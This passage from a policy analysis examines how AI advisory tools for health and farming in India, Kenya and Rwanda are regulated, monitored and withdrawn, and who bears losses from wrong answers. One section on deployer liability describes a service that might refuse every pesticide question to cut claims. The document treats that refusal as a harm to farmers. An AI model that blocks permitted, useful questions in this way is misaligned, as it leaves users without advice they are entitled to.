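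The exclusion doesn't cover advice for patients and caregivers, which CITI Program, a research training provider, calls "generally device territory". India has no matching exclusion for clinicians' software. Instead, the software's risk class depends partly on how well a user can spot a bad recommendation.

Kenya's regulation of medical software is changing. Under *The Pharmacy and Poisons (Pharmacovigilance and Post Market Surveillance) Rules* (Kenya Law, 2022), software already counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, although the Pharmacy and Poisons Board placed AI Consult outside its remit. In April 2026 the board produced a guideline specifically on software. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the board had published it, but Ouma (2026), in *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software*, called it a draft, and Ngugi (2026),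 in *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare*, described the board as still drafting the rules in May. It is therefore unclear how far the guideline already binds developers.

Ngugi reports that the rules cover both symptom checkers and AI that assists clinicians, so the board might reach a different decision about AI Consult today. Most exercise, sleep and nutrition apps are exempt, according to The Star. Developers of other software would have to prove it safe and accurate before selling it. Ouma lists accuracy, sensitivity and specificity among the measures developers should use, but reports no minimum for any of them.

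In Kenya, a rule about data could matter more than a minimum score. An official told The Star that developers must store data in Kenya and not share it with third parties. On a strict reading, that could stop a service from sending questions to a foreign company's model. A developer that removes patients' names, as Penda does, might argue that the rule doesn't apply.

| Software | India | Kenya, under the 2026 guideline | United States |
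|---|---|---|---|
| Diet or exercise app | Outside device law | Mostly outside | Outside if low-risk |
| Symptom chatbot for the public | Device | Device | Generally a device |
| Adviser for clinicians | Device | Device | Outside if it meets all four criteria |
| Chest X-ray software | Device | Device | Device |
| Crop adviser | Outside | Outside | Outside |

A legal definition has little effect until a regulator applies it. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2025), told companies what it would require of AI devices but had not yet begun registering medical devices.

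Rwanda has some of the most detailed rules. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), which took effect that December, require the applicant to choose performance measures in advance, set an acceptable threshold for each and justify it clinically. Two assessors review the application, and a committee recommends whether to approve it. Even under these rules, the developer proposes the threshold and the regulator decides whether the justification is good enough. Requiring developers to set thresholds in advance is still valuable. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, nobody had set a safety margin before the results came in.

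### What law reaches farm advice

Pesticide law regulates the product. In India, a committee set up under the Insecticides Act of 1968 registers each pesticide for particular crops and pests, and the manufacturer must print directions for use on the label or an enclosed leaflet. Kenya's Pest Control Products Board also registers products and controls their labels. These laws are aimed at the companies that make and sell pesticides, not at an app that only gives advice, even if it tells a farmer to use ten times the label dose.

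Labels do give developers a fixed standard for doses, though not for diagnoses or for the decision to spray.

Some places license the people who give advice. In California, anyone who professionally recommends pesticides for farm use must generally hold a state licence and put the recommendation in writing. Many farmers in India ask pesticide dealers what to buy, and the country requires those dealers to have a relevant qualification. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people, and it isn't clear who would need the licence when software gives the advice. In the Ghanaian design, it could be the extension officer who approves each new draft.

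General consumer law is a weak substitute. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers faulty services but excludes free ones, so it probably doesn't reach a free chatbot. It would apply more readily to a company that charges for advice or sells the farmer the wrong product. Either way, a complaint comes after the damage and doesn't set a standard for release.

Livestock are an exception because India's definition of a medical device includes products for animals, and CDSCO gives software that analyses veterinary X-rays as an example. An app may therefore need a licence to diagnose a farmer's sick cow, but it doesn't need one to diagnose her maize, although a wrong answer about either could cost her a season's income.

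No regulator appears to require a minimum accuracy for a crop advisory app. The published accounts of FarmerChat, the five pilots in Kenya and Bihar, KrishokTech and Bharat-VISTAAR don't mention such a requirement, and neither pesticide registration nor consumer law sets one.

### Ministries, funders and ethics committees

Without a regulator, the decision often falls to a ministry, which may also be running the service. India's agriculture ministry, for example, approved the documents in FarmerChat's library, according to OpenAI. In 2026 the agriculture minister launched the ministry's own service, Bharat-VISTAAR, which answers many of the same questions and for which the ministry has published no accuracy test. The ministry is well qualified to judge such services, partly because it has access to the country's farm scientists. But an official who found a serious fault in Bharat-VISTAAR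 would have to report it to the people who launched it.

Funders have leverage because they can refuse to pay for the next stage. The Gates Foundation, which funded the Kenyan trial and the five farm pilots, generally requires grantees to make the products it pays for available and affordable to people in poorer countries. That condition concerns access, not error rates. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, a commentary with two foundation employees among its four writers, goes further and proposes five tests for health tools:

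1. Does the tool help clinicians with their hardest decisions?
2. Does it include patients whom existing records miss?
3. Does the evidence come from ordinary clinical conditions?
4. Can people understand, review and correct its decisions?
5. Does it protect health workers or expose them to blame?

A tool that fails any of these tests should expand more slowly, according to the commentary. The commentary offers the tests as a checklist for ministries, implementers and funders, not as a condition of the foundation's grants. The tests have no numerical thresholds, so a funder that adopted them would still have to decide what counts as failing.

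A funder can also choose not to be involved in the details of a trial. Agweyu and colleagues state that the foundation had no role in designing their trial, analysing the data or deciding to publish.

Ethics committees have power only over research. In Kenya, the Amref committee approved the trial, and the researchers had to report every death or hospital admission to the committee and the trial's safety board within 48 hours of learning of it. Those duties applied only to the trial, and approving it gives the committee no say if Penda later uses the same software on the same kinds of patients in its routine work. Patients may therefore have more outside protection while researchers are testing a tool than after a clinic has adopted it.

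### When the vendor changes the model

The company that supplies the language model can change or withdraw it without consulting a ministry or an ethics committee. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers as a preview in February 2025, announced in April that it would end their access in July, and did so. Developers knew that a preview might not last, but they had only three months to move anything they had built on it.

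The Kenyan trial tested AI Consult with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Penda rents access to the model under OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance while Penda was developing the tool, but Penda had chosen OpenAI's product before the offer. Agweyu and colleagues warn that performance depends on the model version. If OpenAI withdrew the May 2025 release, Penda would have to use a model that neither its auditors nor the trial had tested.

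Even a better model might apply Penda's alert instructions differently and raise twice as many red alerts, or half as many. A deployer can avoid forced model changes by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, but it must then pay for the computers and the staff to run them.

Whether the deployer must test the system again depends on the country. Rwanda FDA sorts changes into three groups:

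| Change | Example | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A new clinical algorithm or intended purpose | Get approval first, possibly with new clinical evidence |
| Moderate | Different performance, same purpose | Possibly notify the regulator |
| Minor | A cosmetic fix to the screen | Record it and include it in the next safety report |

Replacing the language model would probably be a major change, because the model turns a patient's symptoms into advice. In India, any change that may affect safety or clinical performance needs validation and regulatory approval. Both rules are hard to reconcile with a vendor's timetable. Rwanda FDA allows nine months to process a new application. If reviewing a new model took even half that time, a deployer with three months' notice would have to suspend its service or run an unapproved version.

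Strict approval requirements could also delay useful repairs, such as the rules that Noora Health's clinicians add to their triage software. If a regulator treated each added rule as a new clinical algorithm, women would keep sending messages to a system with a known fault until the rule was approved. The regulator could instead approve the procedure for adding rules, including a fixed set of test messages that the software must pass each time. CDSCO's list of abbreviations includes "Algorithm Change Protocol", a name for this kind of arrangement.

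Regulators in Kenya and Rwanda want developers of some AI devices to be able to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. A developer that rents its model from a vendor can do this only while the vendor still offers the old version.

### Who watches the system, and who can stop it

The deployer's staff are usually the first to read the logs, as at Digital Green and Noora Health. They know the service well, but the deployer decides how much they read and whether anyone outside the organization sees their findings.

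Rwanda FDA requires more from manufacturers of devices that use machine learning. They must compare performance with the original test results and check every three months whether the software treats some groups worse than others. Manufacturers of products in the two highest risk categories report to the regulator every quarter, and the rest report twice a year. Manufacturers have ten days to report a serious adverse event and 30 days to report a less serious one. A misleading output or a failed update can count as an adverse event even if no one is injured.

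Kenya's 2022 rules give more people and organisations a duty to report. Health workers must report suspected adverse events immediately, and county governments have 24 hours to pass on serious ones. The company that puts a device on the market must notify the board of serious incidents. Patients must also report suspected harm, but Penda's patients never see AI Consult's advice, so they are unlikely to connect it with a bad outcome.

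The board can quarantine, recall, suspend or withdraw a product. The most urgent class of recall is for defects with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. These powers suit tablets better than software, because the rules define a recall as removing a specific batch and require the person responsible for a company's safety reports to have a degree in pharmacy. A cloud service has no batches, although the board could still order a company to switch it off. A bigger obstacle is that the reporting system is for products the board has authorised. If the board decides a tool isn't a medical device, it may never receive the reports that would give it a reason to reconsider.

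The published accounts of these projects describe no comparable system for farm advice. An extension officer who sees a field ruined by bad advice can tell the developer, who can then decide what to do.

### How Babyl ended

Babyl, a phone-based health service in Rwanda, closed because its parent company ran out of money. The British company Babylon launched it in 2016, and in 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement to offer it across the country. More than two million people registered. Nurses and doctors held the consultations, and Babylon later introduced AI software to help nurses judge the urgency of each case. When Babylon collapsed in August 2023, a buyer took over its British business, but Babyl shut down, less than four years into the agreement.

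A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a service can weigh the service's errors against what patients would do without it. An insolvent company can't keep a service open on those grounds, however low its error rate. Losing a reasonably safe service can harm a caller who lives hours from a clinic as much as a badly chosen error threshold can. Under Kenya's rules, the board withdraws a product because of problems with its quality, safety or efficacy, and Rwanda's new reporting duties cover adverse events, declining performance and updates, but neither would have kept Babyl running.

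Charities face a similar risk when a grant ends, though the model may be a small part of the cost. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient, or roughly $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits, while staff to maintain the software and check its output cost far more. A ministry that depends on an outside service could require the deployer to hand over its clinical rules, test questions and records if it closes, so that another organisation could take over without starting again.

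Few deployers have published a rule for withdrawing a service, so the last column of the following table lists the bodies that control each service or an essential part of it. A device regulator could also act against any of the health systems within its remit.

| System | Who set the threshold | Was it published? | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB X-ray software | WHO set minimum accuracy; each TB programme sets its own cut-off | Yes, for WHO's minimums | The programme; WHO can remove a product from its list |
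| AI Consult | Penda's quality team | Alert instructions only; no maximum error rate | Penda; OpenAI can withdraw the model |
| MATRI | The research team, with its partners | Cut-offs for urgency only | Nivi and its partners |
| Noora Health's triage software | Noora's clinicians | Some of the rules; no acceptance threshold | Noora Health |
| PROMPTS | Jacaranda Health | A confidence cut-off of 0.75; no acceptance threshold | Jacaranda Health |
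| MomConnect's matching tool | Praekelt.org | Yes: the right answer among five at least 50% of the time | South Africa's health department and Praekelt.org |
| FarmerChat | Digital Green | No | Digital Green |
| Pezego-HITL | Its designers | A cut-off of 0.83 for reusing replies; no acceptance threshold | Its operators |
| KrishokTech | Its developers | The rules only; no acceptance threshold | Its developers |
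| Monsoon forecasts | The researchers; the agriculture ministry accepted their test | Yes: better than historical averages | The agriculture ministry |
| Bharat-VISTAAR | The agriculture ministry | No | The agriculture ministry |

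## Who bears the harm that remains

Even a system that passes its acceptance test gives some wrong answers. Suppose the child in Nairobi, the farmer in Bihar and the pregnant woman on WhatsApp each get one.

A red alert from the software persuades a clinical officer to withhold an antibiotic from a boy who has bacterial pneumonia. Three days later he is struggling to breathe, and his mother takes him to a hospital across the city. She pays the bill and loses a week's earnings. She never saw the alert, so she can't mention it to the hospital, and the clinic may never hear what happened. If she does complain, the notes show that the officer decided against treatment and signed the record. The officer may have to answer for the software's mistake, unless the clinic has kept the alert and lets the officer use it as a defence.

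A farmer sprays the pesticide that a phone service recommended. It doesn't kill the caterpillars, and she loses most of her maize as well as the money she spent on the pesticide. She can see the loss, but she has no written record of the advice.

Suppose a chatbot treats a pregnant woman's headache as routine and suggests rest, and that night she has a seizure at home. The hospital records the seizure and its cause, but staff may not ask what advice she had received. Her evidence is the messages on her phone, which she may have deleted for privacy. A field worker in West Bengal told IDR that many households share one phone and that a father may ask why his daughter is looking up periods.

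Damage is easier to trace when it is sudden. In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer in the Chinese province of Anhui sprayed his sesame by drone, following an AI-generated plan, and most of the crop had withered by the next day. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, technicians found that the mixture included fomesafen, a herbicide that farmers shouldn't spray over a whole sesame field. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* puts the loss at 31.5 million won (about $20,000). Even so, nobody has publicly confirmed which AI product he used.

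Records of such cases are also unreliable. The field measured 150 mu, a Chinese unit, or about 25 acres. The summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, gives an area six times as large. A wrong answer that cuts a harvest by a tenth probably won't enter any database, because it leaves no dead field for journalists to report on.

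### What users agree to

Most services put the risk on the user.

| Service | What the provider accepts | Where a dispute goes |
|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat, from Digital Green | At most $100 | Individual arbitration in English, under California law |
| Plantix, a German app that diagnoses crops from photos | No responsibility for losses from using its advice | Courts in Berlin, under German law |
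| The web portal of ICAR, India's farm research council | No liability for ICAR or the government | Indian courts |
| SheGrows AI, a UN service for women farmers in Egypt | No liability for losses from decisions based on its advice | Not stated |

Under Digital Green's *Terms of Use* (2025), a farmer should not rely on FarmerChat's answers "for advice of any kind", even though FarmerChat is a farm adviser. She also agrees to cover Digital Green's costs if someone makes a claim over her use of an answer. She can't join a group claim unless she opts out of the arbitration clause in writing within 30 days. A lawyer is unlikely to take a single claim worth $100, but might take a thousand of them together.

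Plantix's *Terms of Use* (2023) include a similar duty to cover the company's costs and forbid users to post negative statements about the company. A farmer who used the app's forum to warn others about a bad diagnosis could lose his account, although he may complain privately to a named grievance officer.

ICAR advises visitors to its portal to check the information and get professional advice before acting on it. One of its institutes, ICAR-IASRI, says in its *Terms and Conditions* that experts' replies to queries are their personal views. FAO's *Terms of Service* (2026) for SheGrows AI are much easier to understand. They take up about a page, in Arabic and English, and FAO describes the advice in a heading as "guidance, not a guarantee". But as a UN agency, FAO is largely immune from lawsuits in national courts, so the clearer terms don't give the farmer a better claim.

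Health chatbots carry similar warnings. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. Under the company's general terms from December 2024, users should not treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or the fees the user paid in the past year, whichever is larger. Amrita Mahale of ARMMAN, an Indian maternal health charity with its own chatbots, told IDR that accountability "remains an evolving area".

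*AI In Agriculture*, an article on the Indian news site The Secretariat, reports that it is also unclear who would answer for losses if farmers followed advice from Bharat-VISTAAR, India's national farm adviser. The agriculture ministry runs the service, but ICAR and other public bodies supply much of the advice. A farmer with a ruined crop would first have to work out which of them had made the mistake, and ICAR disclaims liability for what it publishes on its portal.

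Courts don't enforce every disclaimer. India's Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that an arbitration clause can't stop a consumer from going to a consumer commission, a tribunal for complaints about goods and services.

### What a claimant would have to prove

The most general claim is negligence, in which the claimant has to show that the other party owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. Brett (2013), in *Legal Liability Resulting From Providing Agronomic Advice*, notes that most Canadian claims over pesticide and fertiliser damage are based on negligence, and that courts ask what care an ordinary dealer or manufacturer would take. Judges can compare a clinician with a competent colleague, but there is no settled equivalent for a chatbot. A claimant in India could cite the country's 2020 telemedicine guidelines, which don't allow AI platforms to counsel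 patients or prescribe medicines.

Proving that a mistake caused harm can be harder than proving carelessness. Courts generally ask whether the mistake more likely than not led to the harm. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures 100 women who then die, and prompt care would have saved 40 of them. Any one woman had only a 40% chance of being saved, so all 100 families could lose their cases even though the chatbot caused 40 of the deaths. Some courts award damages for a lost chance of survival, but many don't.

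Under product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that its product was defective and caused the damage. But AI advice may not be a product. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim from a man after a chatbot gave him false information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The lawyer Ivy Liang explains that the court treated the output as a service, so he had to prove fault. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that the court found no fault because the developer had completed the required safety assessment, taken the measures then available and warned its users. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that the man hadn't shown real harm. The sesame farmer could easily show harm, but he would still need to prove that a developer was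 at fault.

Laws elsewhere also have gaps. India's Consumer Protection Act defines a product as something gaseous, liquid or solid, which does not easily fit advice given over the phone. South Africa's equivalent counts software as goods, but mainly covers goods that people pay for. From 9 December 2026, a new European Union directive treats software as a product. But it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so it may not help a farmer who sells her whole crop.

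A consumer claim is the simplest to bring. Indian consumer commissions charge no fee for small claims, and a farmer can appear without a lawyer. The main obstacle is that the law excludes free services. But India's Supreme Court decided in 1995 that a hospital's free patients count as consumers if the hospital charges other patients, though not if it treats everyone free. By the same reasoning, the law might cover a free chatbot whose provider charges other users.

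### Farmers who sued over human advice

No court in India or Africa appears to have decided a claim over wrong farm or health advice from an AI system, but farmers have won cases over chemicals. SCC Online's *If a farmer suffers crop loss due to the usage of herbicides* (2021) reports the case of a sugarcane grower whose crop was severely damaged after he used a herbicide. He told the local agriculture officer, and the field was inspected and a report written. India's national consumer commission dismissed the sellers' challenge to the order against them.

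South African courts have gone further on liability for advice. In *Bayer v Frost* (1991), a wine farmer sued over what a chemical company's representative had told him about spraying herbicide in his vineyards. The Appellate Division, now the Supreme Court of Appeal, accepted that a company can be liable for a careless statement that persuades a customer to buy. In *Ciba-Geigy (Edms) Bpk v Lushof Plase (Edms) Bpk* (2001), a fruit farmer sued both the dealer and the manufacturer over a weedkiller that had harmed his pear trees. A farmer who uses a chatbot may also have several possible defendants, but has usually not bought anything from them.

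Farmers need paperwork because sellers contest the facts. In records on the legal database Indian Kanoon, one Indian cotton grower alleged that a dealer had recommended a pesticide against mealybugs and that 70–80% of his cotton bolls burnt after he sprayed 54 acres. He could cite a numbered bill for 30 litres. In a sugarcane case on the legal news site LiveLaw, the defence denied that the farmer had used the product and said the dealer had sold it only because the farmer asked for it. In a weedkiller case, also on Indian Kanoon, the distributor blamed the farmer for mixing the chemicals wrongly. An AI developer could make the same arguments and also ask exactly what the farmer had typed or said.

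Official reports can take months, and court cases can take years. Another cotton grower bought his pesticides in August and September 2013, and the agriculture department blamed a wrong combination in a report dated March 2014, according to Indian Kanoon. A smallholder agreed in January 2004 to grow a medicinal plant for a seed company, and sixteen years later judges were still considering whether her complaint could go ahead (Supreme Court of India, 2020).

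These claimants were probably not typical. The cotton grower's 54 acres were about 20 times the size of the average Indian farm. Someone who loses 10,000 rupees on half an acre would lose much of that amount again in travel costs and missed wages before a commission heard the case.

Families who have pursued doctors over remote advice at least knew whom to blame. In 2018 the Bombay High Court refused pre-arrest bail to two doctors who had managed a woman's care by telephone after a caesarean. She had died without either of them examining her. The ruling concerned bail in a criminal case, so it didn't settle whether they were liable.

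### The police complaints over monsoon forecasts

In mid-2017 a farmer in Beed, a district of Maharashtra, filed a complaint with the police alleging that officials of the India Meteorological Department had colluded with seed and pesticide companies to inflate the monsoon forecast. He told the broadcaster NDTV that farmers had spent heavily on seed, fertiliser, pesticides and wages, and then the rain had stopped. The police said they were looking into it. A year later, NDTV reported that a farmers' leader in Parbhani, also in Maharashtra, had filed a similar complaint and asked for cheating charges. The news reports contain no evidence of collusion and no mention of charges being brought or compensation paid.

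Members of parliament took up the question in August 2017, and the minister's reply is recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Monsoon Prediction* (2017). He denied that forecasts often fail and defended the department's record of forecasting rainfall for the country as a whole. When asked whether the government had received and investigated complaints of collusion, he answered that the question "does not arise", although police in Beed had received such a complaint weeks earlier.

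Both sides could be partly right about the weather. Sharma (2017), in *Weatherman can't go to jail because the farmer complains*, pointed out that rainfall was close to normal overall but some regions had dry spells, and that farmers care most about when and where rain falls. So a national forecast can be accurate and still mislead a farmer in Beed. A wrong forecast also doesn't prove cheating, which requires dishonesty.

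### One fault in many fields

A software fault can reach every user at once, whereas a careless extension officer might mislead a few villages. The India Meteorological Department says its tool KALP generates advice by comparing a five-day forecast with threshold values for each crop and growth stage. If someone enters one of those values wrongly, everyone growing that crop at that stage gets the same bad advice in the same week. Digital Green warns in its terms that users who ask similar questions may get the same answer.

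Advice can become wrong because many people follow it. The Secretariat reports that experts worry AI advice could lead too many farmers to plant the same crop, causing its price to collapse at harvest.

A repeated error is at least easier to find. ARMMAN reviewed all of the first 500 queries to its chatbot and now reviews 5% each month, according to IDR. If it picks that 5% at random, a wrong answer to one user has a one-in-20 chance of review. If 60 users get the same wrong answer, reviewers have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer can then correct it for everyone, though 60 people have already received it.

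Errors also vary with language and schooling. The Utah chatbot that passed in English failed in Spanish, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to find the Kenya and Bihar pilots hard to understand. Most language models learn mostly from English text, and low digital literacy is a particular obstacle for women, according to CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion. Differences in vocabulary within one language can also cause errors. Pallavi Lal of Ipas, which runs the Disha Didi chatbot, told IDR that girls used so many different words for menstruation that her team couldn't keep up, and the bot often gave wrong responses.

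An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed among users. Suppose 1,000 farmers in Bihar each ask ten questions in a season, and 900 of them speak Hindi while 100 speak Maithili, a regional language. System A gets 5% of answers wrong in both languages. System B gets 2% wrong in Hindi and 32% wrong in Maithili, which also averages 5%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in total | 500 | 500 |
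| Wrong answers to Maithili speakers | 50 | 320 |
| Farmers with three or more wrong answers | About 12 | About 68 |
| Maithili speakers among them | About 1 | About 67 |

Both systems would pass a test that allowed an overall error rate of 5%. With System B, two-thirds of the Maithili speakers get at least three wrong answers in a season, and they are less likely to be able to complain in English.

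The timing of errors can matter as much as language. One sowing service might mislead 50 of 1,000 farmers every year, while another misleads nobody for 19 years and then all 1,000 in the twentieth. Both are wrong 5% of the time. If 50 farmers lose their crops, they can borrow grain from their neighbours, but if all 1,000 do, the neighbours have none to lend.

### What could absorb the loss

| Source of money | Who can benefit | What it leaves out |
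|---|---|---|
| Trial insurance | Participants whom the research injures | Everyone who uses the tool after the trial |
| Clinic or professional indemnity | Patients who prove negligence or reach a settlement | Harm without proven fault; chatbots with no clinician |
| India's public crop insurance | Farmers, including tenants, who enrol with a listed crop in a listed area | Preventable losses, and most losses on a single farm |
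| Private crop insurance | Policyholders | Causes the policy doesn't cover |
| India's disaster relief | Farmers who lose at least a third of a crop to a listed disaster | Losses from bad advice |

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board requires insurance for the drug trials it approves, but it had placed AI Consult outside its remit. Only the ethics committee or the sponsor could have required insurance for that trial. Indemnity insurance mainly protects the clinic. It pays a patient only if the clinic or its clinician is liable, and the boy's mother in Nairobi may not know she has anything to claim for.

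India's public crop insurance normally pays according to the average yield of an area, not the yield of each farm. Suppose a village has 200 equal plots that usually produce 3,000 kg per hectare, and the scheme pays when the average falls below 2,400 kg. If the farmer in our example loses her whole crop, the average falls to 2,985 kg and she gets nothing. If bad sowing advice ruins 60 plots, the average falls to 2,100 kg and every insured farmer gets 12.5% of the sum insured, including those who lost nothing. The scheme can therefore partly compensate farmers for a mistake that affects a whole village, probably by treating it as a weather loss, but it rarely helps one farmer who sprayed the wrong product.

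Private insurance may fit an individual loss better. India's Kshema Kisan Sathi policy pays a percentage of the crop's value and includes personal accident cover. But a farmer could claim for damage from her own spraying only if she had bought a policy that covered it. Tenants and women who farm land in a relative's name can also have trouble proving what they grow. Ramachandran's *Digitisation rush* raises the question of fair access for both groups in India's digital farm registry.

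A no-fault fund would avoid the argument over negligence. The COVAX programme, which supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had such a fund for 92 economies. It paid compensation for deaths and permanent impairments caused by a vaccine, and a levy of ten cents a dose helped to finance it. No comparable fund appears to exist for AI advice. Such a fund could check claims against the services' own logs. Kisan Sarathi's *Privacy Policy*, for example, covers recordings of consultations between farmers and experts. Bharat-VISTAAR already links to farmer IDs and crop insurance, and NITI Aayog expects it to speed up access to disaster relief. The ministry could therefore, in principle, compare farmers' questions with their later losses.

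### The cost of withholding advice

The people most exposed to wrong answers often have the most to gain from the service. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, notes in *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI* that small farmers describe symptoms in local terms while most scientific material is in English. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) credits AI tools with giving farmers quick, practical guidance in local languages on basic smartphones. Even the sesame farmer had used AI advice for about a year before it ruined his crop.

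If the advice Maithili speakers in the example now get is right half the time, System B raises that to 68%, even though it serves Hindi speakers far better. Switching it off in Maithili would spare them its 320 wrong answers but leave them with about 500 from their current sources. The case for keeping it on is strong as long as its wrong answers are no more damaging than the old ones and farmers don't trust them more. A confident but wrong recommendation to spray may do more damage than a neighbour's wrong guess that the pest will go away.

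The argument supports offering the advice, but it doesn't justify leaving the farmer who gets a wrong answer to bear the whole loss. Providers could reply that paying for losses would force free services to close, and the Hangzhou court rejected strict liability for a similar reason, fearing it would hold back innovation. Whether services would have to close depends on how often the advice does damage. If one in 10,000 of FarmerChat's 1.5 million queries had cost a farmer $200, full compensation would come to $30,000, or two cents a query. At one in 100, it would come to $3 million, or $2 a query. A charity could probably afford two cents a query but not $2, and nobody yet knows which rate is closer to the actual one.

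## Who should set the threshold: the competing answers

Developers and deployers choose most thresholds, while users bear most of the losses. Critics of this arrangement disagree about whether the decision should go to a regulator or ministry, the people exposed to the errors, or an independent evaluator or funder. Deployers also have a serious case for keeping the decision. Who decides would matter less if research could establish how much risk is acceptable, which an American engineer tried to do in the late 1960s.

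### The search for an acceptable level of risk

In 1969 Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with the benefits people got from them. He assumed that past behaviour showed which risks society would tolerate. From these figures he estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them, and that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit.

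Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. Risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and with the sixth power for imposed ones. The two curves cross, so no fixed ratio separates them. The curve for imposed risks depended on only three data points. One was electricity, whose benefit Starr put at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method. On a sixth-power curve, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a million.

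Even a reliable ratio would be hard to apply to advisory systems. The farmer in Bihar chose to call the phone service, but she may have had nobody else to ask. The mother in Nairobi never saw the software's alert, so she had no chance to accept or refuse the risk to her son.

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 review for the US nuclear regulator, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that no single number can express acceptable risk. People choose between options, and a risk worth taking when the alternatives are bad may not be worth taking when they are good. The review covered three ways of deciding: expert judgement, precedents such as Starr's, and formal analysis. None is free of values, and each tends to favour particular interests. Precedent, for example, favours people who already benefit from the risks society tolerates. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore called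 the choice of method a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter".

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected to adding up everyone's gains and losses, because a large enough gain for some people can then justify almost any harm to others. In 2003 he proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The hypothetical farm adviser that makes most of its mistakes in Maithili could be unfair by that test even if Maithili speakers gain from it, for example if the developer could have improved the Maithili version but instead spent the money on making the Hindi version slightly better.

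### Regulators and ministries

A lenient threshold can expose thousands of people to harm, and citizens can hold a public body to account for that through elections, courts and auditors. A regulator can also apply the same rules to every service. Without common rules, a charity that pays nurses to check urgent messages may lose grants to one that skips the checks and reaches more women per dollar. A ministry also has reason to consider harms that a single service might ignore, such as antibiotic resistance or crowded maternity wards.

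This answer has some public support. A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence and then makes recommendations. In Ireland, a jury of 24 met between September and December 2024 and called for strong legislation and regulation of AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

Regulators may know too little to set the threshold well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that managing a technology requires both knowledge of its risks and the capacity to act, and that the conditions for one can conflict with those for the other. A regulator in the capital may have the power to act, while only the helpline's staff know that the nearest hospital has no surgeon at weekends. A ministry may also run the service itself, as India's agriculture ministry does with Bharat-VISTAAR.

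Supporters can reply that a regulator doesn't have to choose every setting. WHO publishes minimum accuracy figures for TB screening and leaves the operating threshold to each programme. A government can also have one agency run a service and another approve it.

### Deployers, provided they are liable

A deployer knows how many nurses are on duty and can find out what callers would do without the service. It can also act quickly. Noora Health's clinicians add a rule when they find a gap, and Penda relaxed alerts that would have interrupted clinicians too often. A regulator might take months to approve either change.

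This argument depends on liability, because a deployer that doesn't pay for mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Suppose a farm service could avoid 40 crop losses a year, worth $200 each, by paying an agronomist $5,000 to check doses. If the service had to cover the $8,000 in losses, it would save money by hiring the agronomist. If it didn't, hiring one would only add $5,000 to its costs.

But few farmers can prove what caused a loss. If only one in four won their claim, the service would expect to pay $2,000, and skipping the checks would again be cheaper. Liability could also make a deployer too cautious. A farmer might win a claim over a wrong answer, but probably not over a question the service declined to answer. The service could therefore pay less in claims by refusing every question about pesticides, which would leave farmers to guess.

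Both problems have possible remedies. A fund could pay farmers without requiring proof of fault, and the deployer could publish the share of questions it refuses. But a deployer has little reason to adopt either measure voluntarily, so under this answer someone must still have the power to impose conditions.

### The people exposed to the harm

In the earlier pneumonia example, the mother and the clinic managers disagreed only about how bad each mistake would be. Her child would suffer from a missed illness, so she has a strong claim to have her judgment of the harms counted. Fischhoff and colleagues add that people without technical training may know things about a hazard that experts overlook.

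One objection is that people ask for too much safety when somebody else pays. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi warned in *Risk Within Reason* that "extravagance is likely" when those who bear a risk don't share the cost of reducing it.

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence for this worry. The researchers asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals in Britain to choose between two scans for bowel disease. In the cancer version, the enhanced scan found one more cancer per 5,000 people but sent more healthy people for a colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false alarms to find the most each person would accept.

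| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Median false alarms accepted per extra cancer found | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Median false alarms accepted per extra polyp found | 22 | 6 |
| Refused to give up the extra cancer detection at any number offered | 27 of 72 | 3 of 50 |

The median patient accepted 4,250 needless colonoscopies for each extra cancer found, the highest number on offer. The researchers told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one in 500 cases, so that many would cause eight or nine perforations. About a third of those who at first refused to trade changed their minds after a further reminder of the harms. Nobody had to give up other care to pay for the colonoscopies.

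A maternal helpline that adopted either group's ratio would tell every woman who wrote to go to hospital. This is because, on the earlier figures, with 2% of messages urgent, MATRI's alarms are worth using only if a missed case is at most about 310 times as bad as a false alarm. But ratios from British bowel screening may not apply to pregnancy in Bihar, where a wasted journey can use up a family's food money.

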